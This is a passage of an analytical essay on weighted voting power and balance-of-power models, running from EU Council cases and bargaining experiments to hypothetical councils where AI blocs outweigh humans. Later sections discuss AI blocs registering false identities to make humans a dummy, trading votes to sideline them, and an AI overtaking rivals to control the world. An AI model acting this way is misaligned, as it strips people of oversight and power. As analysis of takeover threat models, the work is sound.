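The model also fits Luxembourg poorly because it assumes that the Council's members take turns making proposals, whereas under the twelve-vote rule the proposals came from the Commission. Mayer argues that Luxembourg undoubtedly had some chance of being the proposer and was a sought-after source of compromises. That may be true of informal negotiations, where a minister could suggest terms that the Commission then adopted, but the treaty gave Luxembourg no right to make proposals under this rule.

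### Bargaining experiments

In the model, people accept any offer that beats the share they expect if bargaining continues, however unfair it seems. Drouvelis and colleagues tested this with 160 students at the University of Nottingham. Groups of three or four divided 120 points, worth three or four pence each, in up to 20 rounds of bargaining. In each round, everyone submitted a proposal and a computer chose one at random for the group to vote on. Each student played ten games, with changing partners and roles.

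The experiment compared three voting rules. The table gives the average points that players earned, with the model's predictions in brackets.

| Rule | Player with 3 votes | Players with 2 votes (each) | Player with 1 vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| [5; 3, 2, 2] | 69.5 (118) | 25.2 (1) | – |
| [4; 3, 2, 2] | 41.4 (40) | 38.9 (40) | – |
| [5; 3, 2, 2, 1] | 52.8 (44.8) | 29.8 (30.4) | 7.6 (14.5) |

None of these games contains a dummy. The one-vote player in [5; 3, 2, 2, 1] can complete a coalition with the two two-vote players. But in the model, neither of them would propose that coalition, because getting the three-vote player's support instead takes slightly fewer points. The one-vote player's predicted earnings therefore come entirely from its own proposals, as Luxembourg's do. It should propose a quarter of the time and keep 58 points when it does, for an average of 14.5.

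The one-vote player earned about half that. The three smaller players formed a coalition in only 19 of 160 games (12%), while the model predicts 25%. Proposers also generally kept less than predicted. In successful two-player coalitions under [4; 3, 2, 2], they kept an average of 62 points instead of 80. The right to propose did benefit a small party, but considerably less than the theory implies.

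Players with little bargaining power did much better than the model predicts in [5; 3, 2, 2], where the player with three votes has a veto. The predicted payoff for each of the other two was one point, but they averaged 25. Their average fell to about 21 in the last four games, as players gained experience. Across the whole experiment, the share of groups that divided the points equally among all players also fell, from about 35% in the first game to 4% in the last.

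In one part of the experiment in *Characterizing Multiplayer Free-Form Bargaining* (Lu and Stancsics, 2024), 36 students in Zurich bargained in groups of three. Two members of each group could earn 100 points by agreeing with each other, while the third, the dummy, added nothing to any coalition. Each group had five minutes to bargain in an open chat, and the other two players could agree on a division that excluded the dummy. Students who did badly in an earlier computer task were more likely to be given the dummy's role.

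The Shapley value, on which the Shapley-Shubik index is based, gives the dummy nothing in this game. The dummies still received 20 points on average, compared with 33 for an equal share. Equal or nearly equal splits were the most common outcome. Lu and Stancsics attribute results like these to concern for fairness, since the other two players could always have earned more by leaving the dummy out.

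Their result shows that people sometimes share with a party they don't need. It is weak evidence about governments, which answer to voters at home and bargain over much larger sums. The chat was also public, so the two essential players could not arrange to exclude the dummy without the dummy reading their messages. The dummies had no power to insist on their 20 points and depended on the other players' goodwill for them.

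A dummy might also benefit if other parties mistake its votes for power. Maaser, Paetzel and Traub (2019), in *Power illusion in coalitional bargaining*, tested this kind of mistake in groups of five players with equal real power. In one version, every player had one vote and a proposal needed three. In another, the players had 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5 votes and a proposal needed 18. In both versions, any three players could pass a proposal and no two could.

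Inexperienced players with more votes earned more, even though the extra votes were useless. This advantage shrank or disappeared as players gained experience. An earlier version of the study, *Power illusion in coalitional bargaining* (Maaser, Traub and Paetzel, 2017), stressed the "strong evidence" that the illusion exists. Drouvelis and colleagues found no significant difference between the players with three and two votes in [4; 3, 2, 2], where any two players can win. A dummy's votes might therefore impress new partners, but ministers and officials who negotiate together for years would probably learn which votes they need.

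### What power indices leave out

In the 1990s the political scientists Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis argued against using power indices to study the European Union. They objected that the indices ignore what governments want, and so treat an alliance of governments with opposite aims as just as likely as one of governments with similar aims. The indices also leave out procedure, they argued, such as who may propose a measure and who may amend it. Defenders reply that an index is meant to measure only the power that a voting rule gives. Preferences change from one issue to the next, while a voting rule may last for decades, and the people who design it cannot know what its future users will want.

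The objection about preferences is serious for parties that are sometimes pivotal, but not for dummies, whose votes can't matter under any set of preferences. Belgium, for example, had a Penrose-Banzhaf measure of 3/16 under the twelve-vote rule. But if Germany, France and Italy had always voted alike, Belgium's vote would never have mattered, because the three would have cast either 12 votes in favour or none.

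Procedure can give a dummy player influence that a calculation based only on the final vote misses. Mayer's example is the European Commission under the EU's later codecision procedure, in which the Council and the European Parliament jointly adopt laws. Several studies treat the Commission as a dummy there because the other two can pass a law without its approval. Yet the Commission writes the proposals, and Mayer argues that a model counting delay as a loss would give it some power.

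Mayer places the alliance and communication models between the two positions. They include lasting features of the Community, such as the Benelux union, but not what each government wanted on a particular issue. This seems a reasonable compromise if other evidence supports those features. The Benelux partnership was real, for example, but the binding majority vote is an assumption. Mayer concludes that Luxembourg was not a dummy once these features are included. More accurately, Luxembourg was a dummy under the twelve-vote rule and may have had influence from other sources.

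Budget shares are one way to check whether voting power has practical effects. In 2004 the economists Heikki Kauppi and Mika Widgrén argued that voting power explained more of the division of the EU budget than members' needs did. *Gaining Power through Enlargement* (Drouvelis, Montero and Sefton, 2009) uses Kauppi and Widgrén's 1976–2001 data to look for effects of Greece's accession in 1981. Ireland, Italy and the United Kingdom received larger shares of the budget after Greece joined.

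Neither approach to measuring power predicts this pattern well. Luxembourg's Penrose-Banzhaf measure more than doubled in 1981, but Luxembourg is not among the three countries that gained. In the bargaining model, its expected share falls from 6.3% to 4%. Ireland's power fell under both approaches, yet its budget share rose. The bargaining model does predict gains for Italy and the United Kingdom, but only about a tenth of a percentage point each.

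Drouvelis and colleagues caution that budget shares may not reflect everything the governments bargained over, and that other things changed after Greece joined. The data also begin three years after the 1973 enlargement ended Luxembourg's time as a dummy player, so they cannot show how it fared as one.

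## Rules that give a small party a vote that counts

Influence through allies or proposals depends on other parties' cooperation. Changing the voting rule can give a dummy a vote that counts even without that cooperation, but every such change has a drawback. Most of the examples below use [51; 33, 33, 33, 1], in which three AI blocs have 33 votes each, humans have one, and any two AI blocs have enough votes to pass a proposal.

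### Counting parties as well as votes

Suppose a proposal needs 51 votes from at least three of the four parties. Two AI blocs have 66 votes, but they now need a third party's support, which the humans can provide. Any three parties together have at least 67 votes, so any three can pass a proposal. Each party is pivotal when exactly two of the other three are in favour, which happens in 3 of the 8 possible coalitions of those three. All four parties therefore have a Penrose-Banzhaf measure of 3/8. The humans' measure rises from zero, and each AI bloc's falls from 1/2.

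The AI blocs have reason to object, because the weights no longer matter and one vote is worth as much as 33.

A headcount requirement also limits a dictator's power. In [51; 51, 30, 18, 1], requiring three parties leaves the largest bloc with a veto, but it now needs two partners to pass anything. Humans are then pivotal when exactly one other AI bloc sides with the largest bloc, which gives them a measure of 1/4.

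A headcount requirement can fail to give humans power if the weight quota is too high. At a quota of 68, two AI blocs and the humans are one vote short, so humans are a dummy again. If the rule requires k parties, humans are sure to have some power when the k − 1 heaviest AI blocs have a combined weight of at least q − h. Those blocs are one party short and may also be short of weight, but adding the humans meets both requirements. Luxembourg got its one pivotal coalition this way under the EEC's four-of-six condition.

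Under the Treaty of Lisbon, a Commission proposal now needs a double majority of 55% of the European Union's member states, representing 65% of its population. With 27 members, that means at least 15 states. Malta, the smallest, is pivotal whenever exactly 14 other states are in favour and together have enough people. A proposal also passes if no more than three states oppose it, whatever their population. Kirsch, Słomczyński and colleagues calculated in *Double Majority and Generalized Brexit* (2018) that this extra clause changed the result for only 10 coalitions when the Union had 28 members.

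When Britain left, every remaining state's share of both the states and the population rose, but the smallest states still lost power under the double majority. Malta's rescaled Penrose-Banzhaf value fell by more than 4%, while Poland's rose by more than 28%. The departure had lowered the required number of states from 16 to 15. Had it stayed at 16, the small states would have gained power and the large ones would have lost it. *Brexit* (2018) describes the same pattern for departures in general. A likely reason is that when fewer states are required, the population condition decides more votes.

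Malta's loss comes from the rescaling. Kirsch and colleagues' figures imply that the members' measures rose by about 5% in total, so Malta's probability of being pivotal hardly changed.

The two thresholds also affect some states much more than others. According to *Voting power in the Council of the European Union* (2023), changing either one makes almost no difference to a state with about 4% of the population, such as the Netherlands or Romania. Some combinations of thresholds distribute power more unequally than population, which defeats the purpose of counting states.

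### A veto

A rule can instead name the humans and require their consent. If a proposal needs 51 votes including theirs, nothing passes without them, however the AI blocs divide their weight. But humans still need the support of two AI blocs to pass anything. A veto is of little use to a party that suffers under existing arrangements, because deadlock preserves those arrangements for whoever benefits from them.

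Coleman defined a body's "power to act", a measure of how easily it can reach decisions, as the share of all possible coalitions that win. This share is at most 1/2 when the quota is above half the total weight, and it is 1/2ⁿ when n parties must agree unanimously.

Giving a dummy a veto halves the power to act. Without the veto, winning coalitions come in pairs that differ only in whether the dummy belongs, and the veto disqualifies the coalition in each pair that leaves the dummy out. The veto also halves every other party's measure, because the others are now pivotal only when the former dummy is in favour.

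| Rule for weights of 33, 33, 33 and 1 | Measure for humans | Measure for each AI bloc | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 votes | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 51 votes from at least three parties | 3/8 | 3/8 | 5/16 |
| 51 votes, including the humans' | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 100 votes | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/16 |

Giving humans a veto by name reduces the power to act much less than raising the quota until they have one, because the higher quota gives the AI blocs vetoes too. Suppose nine AI blocs have 11 votes each and humans have one vote. A human veto lowers the power to act from 1/2 to 1/4, while requiring all 100 votes lowers it to 1/1,024.

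High quotas cause deadlock even when nobody has a veto. *Average Weights and Power in Weighted Voting Games* gives an upper limit for any set of weights that add up to 1:

power to act ≤ exp(−2(q − 1/2)² / Σw²)

For twenty equal parties and a 75% quota, the upper limit on the share of proposals that pass is 8%, and the exact calculation gives 2%. Real bodies pass a larger share because sponsors usually look for support before they call a vote.

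### Choosing the quota, or drawing it by lot

A quota of 67 works like the headcount in the main example, because it also lets any three parties win. But a small shift of weight among the AI blocs can make humans a dummy again. If voting weights followed something that changes quickly, such as computing power, someone would have to keep recalculating the quota.

A departure can have the same effect. Kirsch and colleagues give the example [3; 3, 1, 1, 1], where the three small parties have some power because they can win together. If one of them leaves and the quota stays at 3, the largest party becomes a dictator.

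No moderate quota works well on average either. If every division of weight among three parties is equally likely, the lightest party holds 11% of the weight on average. The probabilities in *Average Weights and Power in Weighted Voting Games* imply that this party's average rescaled Penrose-Banzhaf value stays below 11% until the quota reaches about 85%.

Other research suggests that a quota near 50% usually makes power proportional to weight. Gafni and colleagues object that these results depend on assumptions about the weights that may not hold. They add that the quota may already be fixed, as when a parliament must use a two-thirds majority.

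Drawing the quota at random avoids the need to know the weights. Oren and colleagues mention an earlier study that did this and bounded how much each party's Shapley-Shubik index varies. If all quotas from 1 to the total number of votes W are equally likely, a party's expected Penrose-Banzhaf measure equals its share of the votes. This is because a party with w votes is pivotal for a coalition of other parties with t votes at exactly w quotas, from t + 1 to t + w, so it is pivotal for each coalition with probability w/W.

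With 100 votes, this is still true if the quota is drawn only from 51 to 100, because each party's measure is the same under a quota of q as under 101 − q. If humans hold one vote, their expected measure is then 1%, however the AI blocs divide the other 99.

The quota would have to be drawn after the vote. In the main example humans are a dummy at 48 of the 50 quotas, so if the parties knew the quota in advance, they would usually know that the human vote didn't matter. A late draw makes the results depend partly on luck. A proposal with 99 votes would fail one time in 50, and one with 51 votes would pass one time in 50. The average power to act would be just under 1/4, about the same as with a human veto, but the veto gives humans a measure of 50%, compared with 1% under the draw.

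### Splitting a bloc into several parties

Requiring a minimum number of parties protects humans only if an AI bloc cannot register as several parties. Suppose the rule requires 51 votes from at least three parties, and one of the AI blocs registers as two parties with 17 and 16 votes. It and either of the other blocs then make up three parties with 66 votes, so they can pass a proposal without the humans. The humans are pivotal only when the other two blocs are in favour and the split bloc is against, so their measure falls from 3/8 to 1/8. If a second bloc also splits in two, the humans' measure falls to zero and they are a dummy.

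Requiring three-quarters of the parties, instead of a fixed number, does not solve the problem. If one bloc registered as 33 parties with one vote each, there would be 36 parties and a proposal would need 27. That bloc would gain a veto and could pass proposals with either of the other blocs, and the humans would lose all their power.

Under a rule that counts only weight, splitting gives a bloc no new way to pass or block a proposal, but it can change power indices, which treat the bloc's parts as separate players. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* gives the example [6; 2, 2, 2], where each party has a third of the power. If one party splits into two with one vote each, each of the four parties has a veto and a quarter of the power, so the two new parties together have half. In [5; 2, 2, 2], the same split lowers that party's total Shapley-Shubik index from 1/3 to 1/6.

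The paper proves that splitting in two can at most double a party's share of power on either index, but can also cut it by a factor proportional to the number of players. Checking whether a useful split exists is NP-hard. These gains matter only if the body divides money or other benefits according to the indices.

A headcount makes the manipulation much easier. Extra identities never hurt a bloc that controls them all, so it can register as many as the rules allow. An AI developer can copy an agent far more easily than a member state of the European Union can split in two. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* calls such manipulation "virtually impossible to detect" in open, anonymous settings such as the internet. A headcount among AI blocs would therefore need someone to check who controls each registered party. A named human veto is safe from such splitting, but it still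 requires a reliable way to establish who the humans are.

### Who can change the rule

A rule that protects a small party lasts only if the other parties don't want to change it or don't have the votes to. Under the three-party headcount, the three AI blocs can together pass anything without the humans, including a return to the old rule, which would raise each bloc's measure from 3/8 to 1/2.

*Minimal Stable Voting Rules* (2025) studies this problem for parties that care only about their own power. Each party prefers some power to none and is indifferent between two rules if it is a dummy under both. The paper also assumes that no rule is better for one party without being worse for another, and that only a party's position in the rule matters, not its name. A rule is stable if no alternative would make some member of a minimal winning coalition better off without making another member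 worse off.

The paper proves that every stable rule has at least one veto player. A rule with only one minimal winning coalition is always stable, since everyone in that coalition must agree to any change. The headcount in the main example has no veto player, so it is unstable.

Gafni (2025), in *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*, assumes instead that voters want outcomes to match their preferences as often as possible. The paper considers rules under which extra support never defeats a proposal, unanimous support passes it and unanimous opposition defeats it. Dictatorship is the only stable one if everyone votes by coin toss and voters who are indifferent between the existing rule and a replacement may choose either. If indifferent voters always keep the existing rule, majority rule among three parties is also stable whatever beliefs the voters share about future votes.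 So are rules under which a proposal passes when one veto player and at least one partner from a given list support it.

Simple majority in [51; 33, 33, 33, 1] amounts to majority rule among the three large parties, which makes humans a dummy because their single vote never affects the result. By this test that rule is stable, while the headcount rule that would give humans a vote that counts is unstable. *Minimal Stable Voting Rules* classes both as unstable. The two papers disagree about majority rule among three because two parties who agree already get the outcome they want but could still gain power by excluding the third.

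Parties may also reject a change that benefits them now if they expect it to lead to a worse one. Gafni found that this foresight makes more rules stable in bodies of four and five voters.

Many constitutions have a stricter rule for amendments, but it does not necessarily protect a small party. Suppose ordinary decisions need 51 votes including the humans', while amendments need 75 votes from anyone. The humans can veto any ordinary decision, but they are a dummy on amendments, because the three AI blocs have 99 votes together and two AI blocs plus the humans have only 67. Abolishing the human veto would raise each AI bloc's measure on ordinary decisions from 1/4 to 1/2. The veto therefore survives only while at least one AI bloc wants to keep it.

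*Minimal Stable Voting Rules* proves that a pair of voting rules, one for ordinary decisions and one for amendments, is unstable if nobody can veto amendments. A simple majority for ordinary decisions with two-thirds for amendments is therefore unstable when the players are individual legislators. A pair is stable if amendments require only the consent of one fixed group that includes everyone with power over ordinary decisions.

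The paper suggests that disciplined parties explain why real constitutions last. Neither main American party can amend the US constitution without the other. The Chinese Communist Party held 2,119 of the 2,980 seats in a recent National People's Congress, enough to pass laws and amendments alone. This explanation is hard to test, because the same constitution can be unstable when the players are legislators and stable when they are parties. The model also leaves out habit, legal principle and the difficulty of reform, any of which might preserve a rule that the powerful would gain by changing.

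A veto on amendments may not be enough either. Gafni warns that ordinary decisions usually cover budgets, appointments and emergencies, and that whoever controls those decisions can make the higher rule ineffective. If humans could block amendments but were a dummy on ordinary votes, the AI blocs could leave the constitution unchanged and stop funding the court that enforced it.

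## Balances of power where nobody votes

A voting rule protects a small party only if the large parties obey it. States at war, or rival generals after a coup, can ignore a vote and take what they want by force. A party's weight is then its share of all the resources the parties could use in a fight, and the quota is the share a coalition needs to overpower everyone else.

In the model in *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006), strength works like voting weight, and a coalition wins if it has more than a fraction α of the total. This is the same as having more than α/(1 − α) times the strength of everyone outside it. If attackers and defenders fight equally well, α is one half and the stronger side wins. If attackers need twice the defenders' strength, α is two-thirds.

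Suppose four countries, A, B, C and D, have strengths of 35, 34, 26 and 5, and the stronger side always wins. Any two of A, B and C have a combined strength of at least 60, while any one of them together with D has at most 40. D is therefore a dummy, meaning that it can never turn a losing coalition into a winning one. In a council D would keep its five votes, useless as they are, but without a council the other countries can take its resources.

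Staying out of a war also differs from abstaining in a council, because an abstention works like a vote against, while a country that stays out of a war helps neither side. A has far less than half the total strength, but it can still conquer D if B and C stand aside, so D's survival depends on whether they would.

### Countries that no coalition needs

Theorists of international relations have long argued that states protect one another in this way, by joining forces against any state that threatens to dominate. Niou and Ordeshook turned this idea into a mathematical model in *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems* (1986), and developed it at book length with Rose in *The Balance of Power* (1989). The only explicit rule in their game is that any player can overcome a weaker adversary. National leaders want more resources, but also want their countries to survive. Before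 they attack or form an alliance, they consider what position it would leave them in.

Niou and colleagues distinguish two kinds of stability. A system is stable if no state risks losing its sovereignty. Resource stability is stricter and requires that shares of wealth and power change only when some economies do better than others. A country in a system that meets only the first condition could therefore lose most of its territory, as long as it survives.

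In the theory, system stability requires every country to belong to at least one minimal winning coalition. A country that belongs to none is "inessential", which is the same as being a dummy, and the others can eliminate it.

Changing the strengths to 48, 27, 20 and 5 shows why belonging matters. D still has 5, but A and D together now have 53, so D belongs to a minimal winning coalition. If A and B plan to divide D's resources, B cannot let A take more than 2 of the 5, because A would then have more than half of the total and could conquer B as well. But D can offer A the same 2 units without a fight. If A accepts, D survives and the strengths become 50, 27, 20 and 3.

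The transfer also protects D from further attacks. A now has 50 units, exactly as many as the other three combined, so it cannot beat them together. None of the three will help A gain anything, because one more unit would let it conquer them all. They also have reason not to fight each other, since a country that was losing could surrender to A. D survives but has lost two-fifths of its resources, so the original distribution was system stable but not resource stable.

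With strengths of 35, 34, 26 and 5, D has no such escape. Even if it gave A everything, A would have only 40. If it gave away only part, however it divided that part among the three large countries, any two of them would still have at least 60, and any one of them together with D would have at most 40. D would still be a dummy and would face the same threat again. It also can't offer itself as an ally, because the other members of any winning coalition that includes D would also win without it, and could then divide D's resources too.

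*Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems* (Niou and Ordeshook, 1990) presents a later version of the model, in which the only resource-stable distributions are those where one country has exactly half the total. The other half can be divided among the remaining countries in any way. With strengths of 50, 49 and 1, the country with 1 is as safe as the country with 49, just as the two have equal power in the voting game [51; 50, 49, 1].

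This protection is fragile, however. If the largest country gains one unit, it can conquer the others, and they cannot stop it. Niou and Ordeshook claim to have proved only that a balance of power secures every state's sovereignty in at least one abstract world, which they compare to the frictionless planes of elementary physics.

### Whether anyone would defend an outsider

In the theory so far, a threatened country has to save itself by being useful to others. *The Balance of Power: Formal Perfection and Practical Flaws* (Horowitz, 2001) shows that relaxing this requirement protects more countries. If the threatened country must be a crucial partner in the coalition that deters the attack, the model guarantees that members of minimal winning coalitions lose no resources. The guarantee extends to countries outside every minimal winning coalition if it is enough that some coalition can deter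 the attack, even one that doesn't need the threatened country.

Suppose countries A, B, C and D have strengths of 35, 34, 26 and 5, and A threatens D. B and C have a combined strength of 60, so they can defeat A without D's help. This protects D under the looser requirement, but not under the stricter one, because D is not crucial to the coalition. As long as no country has more than half the resources, the others can together defeat a single attacker, so almost every country is protected from an attack by one country under the looser requirement.

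Horowitz calls the looser requirement the traditional one, and historically it may well be. But D is a dummy, so even if the large countries can defend it, the arithmetic gives them no reason to. However they divide D's 5 units, the same coalitions among them can win as before. A losing coalition has at most 35 units, so even all of D's resources would bring it to only 40, still too few to win.

The same is true of any dummy, since adding all its strength to a coalition never changes the result. So when others absorb a dummy, the balance of power among them does not change, and nobody becomes less safe. Absorbing a country that is sometimes pivotal can change that balance, because its resources could give some coalition a majority it lacked. In the system with strengths of 48, 27, 20 and 5, B and C must worry about D's fate, because D's resources would take A past half.

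A dummy's safety under the looser requirement therefore depends on something outside the model, such as a treaty, a trade route or dislike of the aggressor. Luxembourg, for example, had forces too small to affect any war between the European powers, but in 1867 those powers guaranteed its neutrality. Luxembourg could not enforce the guarantee, though it may have helped the country stay independent until August 1914, when Germany occupied it on the way to France. Luxembourg recovered its independence after Germany's defeat.

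Niou and colleagues test their theory on much the same period, studying how Europe's great powers formed alliances from 1871 to 1914 and resolved conflicts from 1875 to 1914. None of the great powers disappeared in those years, which is consistent with system stability. But because the test covers only a few strong states that all survived, this is limited evidence about what happens to a country that nobody needs. The test also depends on how one measures strength. In the examples above, shifting a few percentage points between countries can decide whether a small one is essential.

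### Why attackers might stop

Wagner (1986), in *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power*, explains a victim's survival by rivalry between its attackers. *Balance of Power and System Stability*, a later study that simulates such systems over the internet, notes that Wagner defines system stability the same way Niou and Ordeshook do, as every state being able to guarantee its own continued existence.

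Suppose three countries have strengths of 40, 35 and 25, and the two strongest attack the weakest. Both seize territory as they advance. If the country with 40 gains more than 10 units, it will have more than half of the total and can conquer its ally next. Its ally therefore has to change sides before that happens, and the victim survives with whatever it has left. How much that is depends on how quickly an attacker can absorb resources and how long the others need to redirect their forces. Wagner regards those details as somewhat artificial and stresses the general point that victims keep their independence partly because states cannot stop their allies from exploiting the division of the spoils.

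Emerson Niou and Robert Powell each pointed out to Wagner that the victim could do better by making a transfer in advance, giving one attacker just enough to reach half, as D did above. This works only if the other attacker has no chance to respond before the transfer is complete. Otherwise that attacker can make a counter-offer, and the victim will prefer to join it against the intended recipient.

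If the two stronger countries could make a binding promise to share the spoils and not attack each other, neither would have a reason to rescue the weakest. Wagner concludes that a greater ability to make binding agreements may make a system less stable, and that conflicts of interest promote stability. In Wagner's model, systems of two to five countries can be stable, and three is in one sense the most stable number. The more stable of the peaceful distributions of power are unequal.

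This does little to help a dummy. The attackers can divide D's 5 units without any of them coming close to half, so none of them has to change sides in time to save D.

### When the victors fight again

A dummy player can become useful once someone else has been eliminated. Acemoglu and colleagues study a setting in which a winning coalition removes everyone outside it, and its members may then turn on each other. Nobody can make binding promises or buy off an attacker. The final survivors divide a prize in proportion to their strength, so each wants the others to have as little strength as possible.

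When the stronger side always wins, two survivors of unequal strength cannot coexist, because the stronger eliminates the weaker. Three can coexist if none is stronger than the other two combined. Any two of them could eliminate the third, but the weaker of the two refuses because it would be eliminated next.

Suppose, for example, that countries A, B, C and D have strengths of 35, 34, 26 and 5. A, B and C could eliminate D and then live in peace. A, B and D could instead eliminate C, and peace would also follow, because B and D together have 39 and can restrain A. A and B prefer to eliminate C because each then gets a larger share of the prize. A's share would be 35/74, or 47%, rather than 35/95, or 37%. So C disappears and D, the dummy, survives. D cannot affect who wins the first fight, but A and B need it to prevent a second fight.

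A country that isn't a dummy can also be eliminated. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of strengths of 2, 4, 7 and 10. The weakest party belongs to a minimal winning coalition with the strongest, since together they have 12 of the 23 units. Yet the other three eliminate it, because they can coexist without it and no group of three that includes it would last. If the weakest could transfer strength, as in Niou and Ordeshook's theory, it could give 1.5 units to the strongest, bringing that party to exactly half the total, and survive with the remaining 0.5.

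Whether a dummy survives therefore depends on what the parties can do to each other as well as on their strengths. If they can transfer part of their resources, a small party survives by being pivotal. If defeat means total elimination, its survival depends on whether it can keep the peace among the eventual survivors. These outcomes can change abruptly, since under majority rule adding or removing a single member makes any stable coalition in this model unstable.

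### When defence has the advantage

An advantage for defenders raises the quota. A traditional military rule of thumb is that attackers need three times the strength of a prepared defender, which corresponds to a quota of 75%.

A small party is completely safe if it can hold out against everyone else combined. If its share of total strength is h, this requires that attackers need at least (1 − h)/h times the defenders' strength to win. The required ratio is 9 to 1 for a party with 10%, 19 to 1 for one with 5%, and 99 to 1 for one with 1%. A veto in weighted voting depends on the same condition.

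A smaller defensive advantage can still protect D against smaller groups of attackers. If D has 5 units and fights alone, A has seven times its strength, A and B together have almost fourteen times, and all three large countries have nineteen times. If attackers need ten times the defender's strength to win, no single country can conquer D, but any two of the large countries can, because even B and C, the weakest pair, have twelve times its strength. As long as other countries stay out of the fight, a greater defensive advantage can only make D safer.

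Its effect on D's value as an ally is less regular. If everyone outside an attacking coalition resists it, D is a dummy until attackers need 1.5 times the defenders' strength. D is then pivotal up to a ratio of about 1.9, a dummy again up to about 2.2, pivotal up to about 2.8, and a dummy from there to 19. A rising quota produces the same erratic pattern in a council.

Defence can even hurt a small party by letting stronger parties trust each other. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that a higher α can make smaller coalitions stable, so it does not necessarily produce a larger ruling coalition. The table applies their model to three parties with strengths of 3, 4 and 5.

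| Attackers need more than this multiple of the defenders' strength | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 1 to 1.25 | 3, 4 and 5 |
| 1.25 to 1.33 | 4 and 5 |
| 1.33 to 1.4 | 3 and 4 |
| 1.4 to 1.67 | 4 and 5 |
| 1.67 to 2 | 3 and 5 |
| 2 to 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 3 or more | 3, 4 and 5 |

At a multiple of 1, the party with 4 protects the party with 3, because if the weakest fell, the party with 4 would be next. At 1.25, the party with 5 can no longer overpower the party with 4, so those two can safely eliminate the weakest. Between 1.67 and 2, the weakest survives because the strongest can no longer overpower it and together they can eliminate the party with 4. The weakest can hold out against both of the others only when the multiple reaches 3. A moderate advantage for defence can therefore leave a weak party worse off than no advantage.

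When attackers have an advantage, the quota falls below half, and two opposing coalitions could each win by striking first. Horowitz lists offensive technology among the things that can make a balance of power fail, along with economic growth, alliances that are slow to change, reluctance to fight, and uncertainty combined with a taste for risk.

### Uncertain, costly and changing strength

Votes are easy to count, but nobody knows for certain who will win a war. Polborn and Polborn (2025), in *Power Consolidation*, assume that attackers with total strength a defeat defenders with total strength d with probability

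aᵐ / (aᵐ + dᵐ)

where m measures how decisive strength is. As m grows, the stronger side becomes almost certain to win, and the sharp quota returns.

Under this formula, no party with any strength is an exact dummy. If m is 2 and A, with a strength of 35, fights B and C, with a combined strength of 60, A wins 25% of the time. Adding D's 5 units to A's side raises that to 31%, so D has something to offer an ally.

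That does not make D safe. Polborn and Polborn study three players and find that a sufficiently weak one stays out of a fight between the other two, then has to face the winner. With strengths of 48, 47 and 5, and m still at 2, the weakest player has a 1.1% chance of being the last survivor if it stays out and a 0.6% chance if it joins the weaker of its rivals. In peacetime it would have 5% of the benefits of power. On average, both rivals gain from the fight at its expense.

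The cost of fighting can endanger the weak. War destroys part of what the winner hopes to gain, which discourages the strong from fighting each other and can leave the weakest as the only attractive target. In an example from Polborn and Polborn, three players have 50%, 40% and 10% of the power and m is 2.2. Without war costs, nobody attacks. Polborn and Polborn then add costs that are higher the more evenly matched the two sides are. By their formula, a war between the two strongest would destroy 38% of the prize, while a war between the strongest and the weakest would destroy only about 3%. The strongest now attacks the weakest, and the middle player stays out because it expects peace afterwards.

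A country that wins a war may also add the loser's resources to its own, whereas a party that wins a vote usually has the same number of votes next time. Economic growth changes the shares as well. Suppose a country with 48% of the resources is growing faster than its neighbours. Together they can defeat it now but not once it passes half, so they have a reason to attack while they are stronger. Niou and colleagues extend their theory to preventive wars of this kind, and to war costs and geography. As the shares shift, a small country that was needed to complete the coalition against a rising power may soon become a dummy.

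## Whether AI blocs would need humans as partners

A small party that can complete a winning coalition still needs willing partners. Suppose two AI blocs have 45 and 40 votes, humans have 15, and a proposal needs 51. Any two of the three can pass it, so humans have as much power as either bloc, and each has a Penrose-Banzhaf measure of 1/2. Both blocs might therefore compete for human support, but several writers on AI risk expect them to ignore humans, because the two blocs also have a majority together and may find it easier to deal with each other.

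### Why AI blocs might court humans

The argument that AI blocs would court humans has three premises:

1. The AI blocs have conflicting aims.
2. No AI bloc can win alone.
3. Human support would turn some losing group of AI blocs into a winning one.

If all three are true, each bloc has a reason to bid for human support, and humans can ask for something in return. Thane Ruthenis describes a version of this idea, and rejects it, in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*. An AGI is an AI system whose general abilities match or exceed a human's, and a misaligned one has aims that conflict with what people want. In this version, misaligned AGIs would probably have aims that conflict with each other's too, so people could set them to supervise one another and give each a reason to side with humans against the rest.

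Whether human support can tip the balance is a matter of arithmetic, since it depends on how evenly the AI blocs can split.

Any answer to whether a bloc can win alone is a forecast. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, call this a hard question in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book. They find it plausible that one AI will make a breakthrough, overtake its competitors and control the whole world.

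Guive Assadi thinks a sudden breakaway is unlikely. In *The case for AI property rights*, last edited in January 2026, Assadi gives a 5–10% chance of a "software intelligence explosion", in which AIs improve their own software ever faster. The estimate starts from a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth. In that model, progress accelerates if each doubling of total research effort more than doubles the software's efficiency, and fizzles out otherwise. Assadi thinks the odds that past AI research met this condition may be about even. But past progress also depended on growing supplies of chips and data, which could not keep pace with an explosion.

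This is one person's guess from noisy data, and even if it is right, it doesn't establish the premise. A bloc needs only a little more than half the weight to become a dictator, and it could reach that gradually.

The argument is weakest where it relies on the AI blocs having conflicting aims, because parties with conflicting aims often make deals. Suppose the AI bloc with 45 votes badly wants one proposal and the bloc with 40 badly wants another. Each mildly dislikes the other's proposal, and humans oppose both. If everyone votes on the merits, both proposals fail, and humans are pivotal each time. If the AI blocs trade votes, both proposals pass by 85 to 15.

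Humans are pivotal exactly when the two AI blocs disagree, which is half the time if each bloc votes by coin toss. If vote trading leads the blocs to agree on 90% of proposals, humans decide only the other 10%, even though no one's voting weight has changed.

Humans can try to break up such a deal. Suppose the three parties are dividing 100 units of a resource, and the AI blocs agree to take 50 each. Humans can offer one of them 60 and keep 40. The excluded bloc can then make a better offer to either of the others. These counteroffers can continue indefinitely, because every division leaves some pair who could do better together. Human votes therefore keep their value as long as humans can make an offer before the AI blocs reach a binding agreement.

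### Deals that humans could not join

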